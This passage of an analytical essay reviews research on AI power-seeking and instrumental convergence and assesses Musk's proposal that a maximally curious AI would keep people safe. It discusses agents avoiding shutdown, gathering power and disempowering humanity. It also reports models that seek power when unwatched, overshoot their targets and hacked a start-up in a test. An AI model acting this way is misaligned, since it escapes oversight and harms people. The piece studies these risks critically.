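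These results hold for optimal policies in finite worlds. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that such agents would accumulate resources at other agents' expense. The shutdown result also assumes a very patient agent. An agent that cares only about its next step is equally likely to go left or right if every state has the same chance of a high reward. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) extends the theory from optimal policies to learned ones. Neither version gives a reason to think that designers would choose an agent's goals at random.

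### Gallow's criticisms and Tarsney's reply

Gallow assumes, for the sake of argument, that an AI's desires are random. In a single decision between two actions, such an AI is equally likely to prefer either one. This result has little bearing on Bostrom's argument, which is about preparing for later decisions. Over several decisions in a row, Gallow finds that an AI with random desires is more likely to choose actions that allow more choices later. For example, suppose an agent is offered a different prize on each of five days, and taking one ends the game. The first prize is its favourite only one time in five, so on the first day it waits four times out of five.

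Wanting more choices can conflict with wanting to survive. Gallow imagines an agent that can either stay safe, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and choose again if it lives. All else being equal, an agent with random desires would tend to choose roulette, because it can lead to more choices.

Gallow also finds that agents tend to leave less to chance and, in many cases, to keep their present desires, but that they have no general tendency to acquire resources. Even with the tendencies Gallow finds, any particular disaster could be very unlikely. Similarly, people who pick a number between one and a billion are more likely to choose 500,000,000 than 456,034, but very few choose either.

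Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, partly answers Gallow with a more general definition of power. An agent gains power when it can bring about a wider range of outcomes, or make them more or less likely. An agent with random goals is more likely to choose an option that lets it do everything another does and more. If the option extends what the agent can do in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it, and may take a small risk to get it. More money or energy might come close to this, though Tarsney admits that few real choices offer a gain without closing off something else.

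Often, though, neither of two options clearly gives the agent more power. Tarsney proves this with an example. In the case of four possible outcomes, one power lets the agent rule out an outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. The other power makes one outcome three times as likely as each of the rest.

| Agent | Expected value if it rules out an outcome | Expected value if it boosts an outcome |
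|---|---|---|
| Likes every outcome except one | 1 | 5/6 |
| Likes only one outcome | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An agent that is easy to please prefers to rule out the bad outcome, while one that is harder to please prefers to boost the good one. An observer has to know something about their goals to predict their choices. An agent that has already achieved a limited goal resembles the one that is easy to please, so it would mainly want protection. This fits Bostrom's claim that such an agent would spend its surplus on checks and defences.

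Tarsney thinks predictions about power-seeking become much more reliable when an agent has a good chance of almost absolute power, because nearly every goal benefits from the ability to choose almost any outcome. The theorems are much less predictive where many agents compete and seizing power is risky. Agents also don't always have to compete for power. For example, if a group of friends will order whatever pizza anyone suggests, each of them can get any pizza they want.

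Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the usual case for catastrophe has to show that power is useful to agents with many different goals, that the agents will actually pursue it, and that they will pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Money would help most people, but most wouldn't rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they also care about fairness and other people.

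Limited goals make this objection stronger. The paperclip agent has at most 0.01 left to gain, so if it also counts harming people as a loss of 0.02, no amount of checking will justify the harm. An agent that gains a point for every paperclip could outweigh the same loss by making one more. A ceiling on reward may not stop an agent from gathering resources, but it can let even a weak concern for people restrain it. The ceiling doesn't protect people from an agent that lacks this concern.

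### Power wanted for its own sake

All these arguments treat power as a means to something else. Hayashi and Takahashi (2025) argue in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* that a very general agent might also seek power for its own sake. They start from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical ideal of an agent that considers every environment a computer could simulate and plans the best course of action. AIXI would need unlimited computing power. A variant, Self-AIXI, avoids some of the planning by learning to predict its own behaviour.

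The version they study includes a penalty $D$ for the gap between the best policy and the agent's prediction of its own behaviour. Hayashi and Takahashi show that, with $I$ as the agent's empowerment, this penalty can be part of an estimate of empowerment:

$$\text{estimated empowerment} = I - D$$

As the agent improves, the gap closes and the estimate rises. Hayashi and Takahashi conclude that seeking power can be part of how a universal agent explores, even when power brings no immediate reward.

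The equation doesn't fully support this conclusion, because closing the gap raises the estimate but not the empowerment. In the room of 121 cells, empowerment can't exceed 6.92 bits. If the gap falls from 3 bits to 0, the estimate rises from 3.92 bits to 6.92, but the agent gains no options and no new reason to look for a larger room. Hayashi and Takahashi also note that the weight on the term can shrink over time, so that the assigned reward eventually dominates.

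Their example has a similar problem. An agent chooses between two regions that bring the same short-term reward, one with many options and one with few. They say an agent that cares only about assigned reward might be indifferent, whereas one that seeks empowerment would choose the region with more options because it might discover useful strategies there. But an agent that looks further ahead would also choose that region to increase its assigned reward, so the choice doesn't show that an agent wants power for its own sake.

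A clearer test would offer the agent options it knows it will never use. An agent with a permanent reward for empowerment would still seek them, just as strongly after meeting all its other goals, much as Reid thought people want power for its own sake. Hayashi and Takahashi's work is theoretical and assumes unlimited computing power, so it identifies a possible source of power-seeking but doesn't show how common power-seeking is in real systems. They warn that the same concern applies to an AI scientist that seeks the truth purely out of curiosity.

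### Would a maximally curious AI be safe?

Elon Musk, who founded the AI company xAI, has proposed almost exactly that kind of AI as a safety measure. He argues that an AI with as much curiosity as possible would protect people because they are interesting. Huxiu's *马斯克谈超级智能与具身智能* (2026), a Chinese version of his conversation with the biographer Walter Isaacson that October, reports that he still holds this view. Musk wants developers to build in a search for truth and curiosity about the universe, so that an AI would regard human civilisation as a valuable specimen. He compares people's future position to that of chimpanzees in a nature reserve, with the AI observing people from a distance and not trying to rule them.

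The proposal has some merit. People keep changing, so an agent that stops observing them becomes uncertain about them again, and they keep producing new languages, inventions and games to learn about. Their extinction would end that supply permanently, whereas a rock could still be studied in a thousand years. A patient agent that wanted to learn as much as possible might therefore take great care to keep people alive. It might also leave them alone to see how they normally behave.

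The argument depends on how patient the agent is. Suppose it can learn 2 bits a day by watching a city, or 1,000 bits immediately by taking the city apart. With a discount factor of 0.999 per day, watching is worth 2,000 bits, so the agent leaves the city intact. With a factor of 0.99, watching is worth only 200 bits, so it takes the city apart.

It also depends on what "curious" means. An agent that seeks prediction error might prefer television static to people, and one that seeks learning progress would lose interest in people once its predictions stopped improving. A reward for information gain fits Musk's proposal better, but studying everyone may add little to studying a few. Suppose the agent wants to know the average of some human trait, and its initial uncertainty about that average is similar to the uncertainty in measuring it from one person. By the formula for repeated measurements,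 1,000 people would provide about 5 bits of information and eight billion about 16, so the agent would get nearly a third of the information from a tiny fraction of humanity. It could ask other questions about individuals, but the answers might not be worth the resources needed to support eight billion people.

Being interesting doesn't guarantee good treatment, either. Butler found monkeys interesting, yet he shut them in an empty box for hours. Because experiments often reveal more than observation, a curious AI could cause a famine to learn how societies respond. Musk's defenders could add a rule against harmful experiments, but people's safety would then depend on that rule rather than on the AI's curiosity.

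Bostrom warns against relying on instrumental reasons to keep an AI safe, because its behaviour can change as soon as something else serves its goal better. An AI that protects people only because they are informative could lose its reason to do so when it finds something more informative. By Tarsney's definition, free information can never reduce an agent's power. Agents with very different goals would therefore have reasons to seek it, so curiosity does little to distinguish a safe AI from a dangerous one.

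Even if the proposal worked, people would survive but lose control. Musk seems to accept this, since he told Isaacson that people can't expect to stay in charge of a far more intelligent machine. In July 2026, *Musk says 'enjoy the ride' on AI, hours before control crisis* (The News International, 2026) described a similarly fatalistic interview, published shortly before OpenAI revealed that its models had hacked a start-up during a security test. xAI may not be in a strong position to set an example for other developers. *Not ‘Used to Losing’* (Pearl, 2026) cites a report that Musk told staff at Cursor, a newly acquired coding company, that xAI had fallen behind.

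The idea therefore remains a hope about how an AI would behave. It lacks an exact definition of the curiosity involved and a proof that this curiosity would protect anyone. Curiosity might still be useful in a machine that already cares about people, but without that concern it gives people very little security.

### What a trained system keeps

Musk's proposal also requires curiosity to last, but exploration bonuses usually act only during training. Afterwards, the designers normally stop calculating the bonus, and the agent keeps the behaviour it has learned. The caps in the table limit the reward, so they don't necessarily limit what the agent does later. A system that has learned to open every door may keep opening doors even though the bonus for doing so would have faded by then.

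Thorstad describes two experiments in which agents learned something different from what their designers intended. One agent learned to cut down trees as fast as possible where trees were common, and caused deforestation elsewhere. Another was trained to open chests with keys. In a new environment with plenty of keys, it ignored the chests and collected keys as if they were valuable in themselves, although they had been useful only for opening chests. An agent that learned to gather resources for a limited goal might similarly keep gathering them after achieving that goal.

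*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) cites evidence that, among language models playing games, those fine-tuned to maximise the game's reward took the most power-seeking actions. The paper adds that punishing such actions may teach a model to seek power when nobody is watching, because power often still helps it earn reward.

Thorstad thinks that language models are much less likely than simple agents to confuse keys with chests. When Thorstad asked GPT-4o about hoarding keys, it explained why that would be a mistake. But a model that can explain a mistake may still make it. In the experiments by Pihlakas and colleagues, some language models drove their levels far past the target even though they could see the rules throughout.

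None of these experiments measured whether curiosity survives training. To test this, researchers could train one agent with a novelty bonus and another without, then stop all learning and remove the bonus. Both agents would need a memory of what they had recently seen. Each agent would pass an unfamiliar side room with nothing useful in it on the way to an assigned goal. If only the agent trained with the bonus kept entering such rooms, it would have retained a habit of exploring. If it entered them less often after seeing many new rooms, and more often after a period without any, the training would have produced something closer to an appetite.
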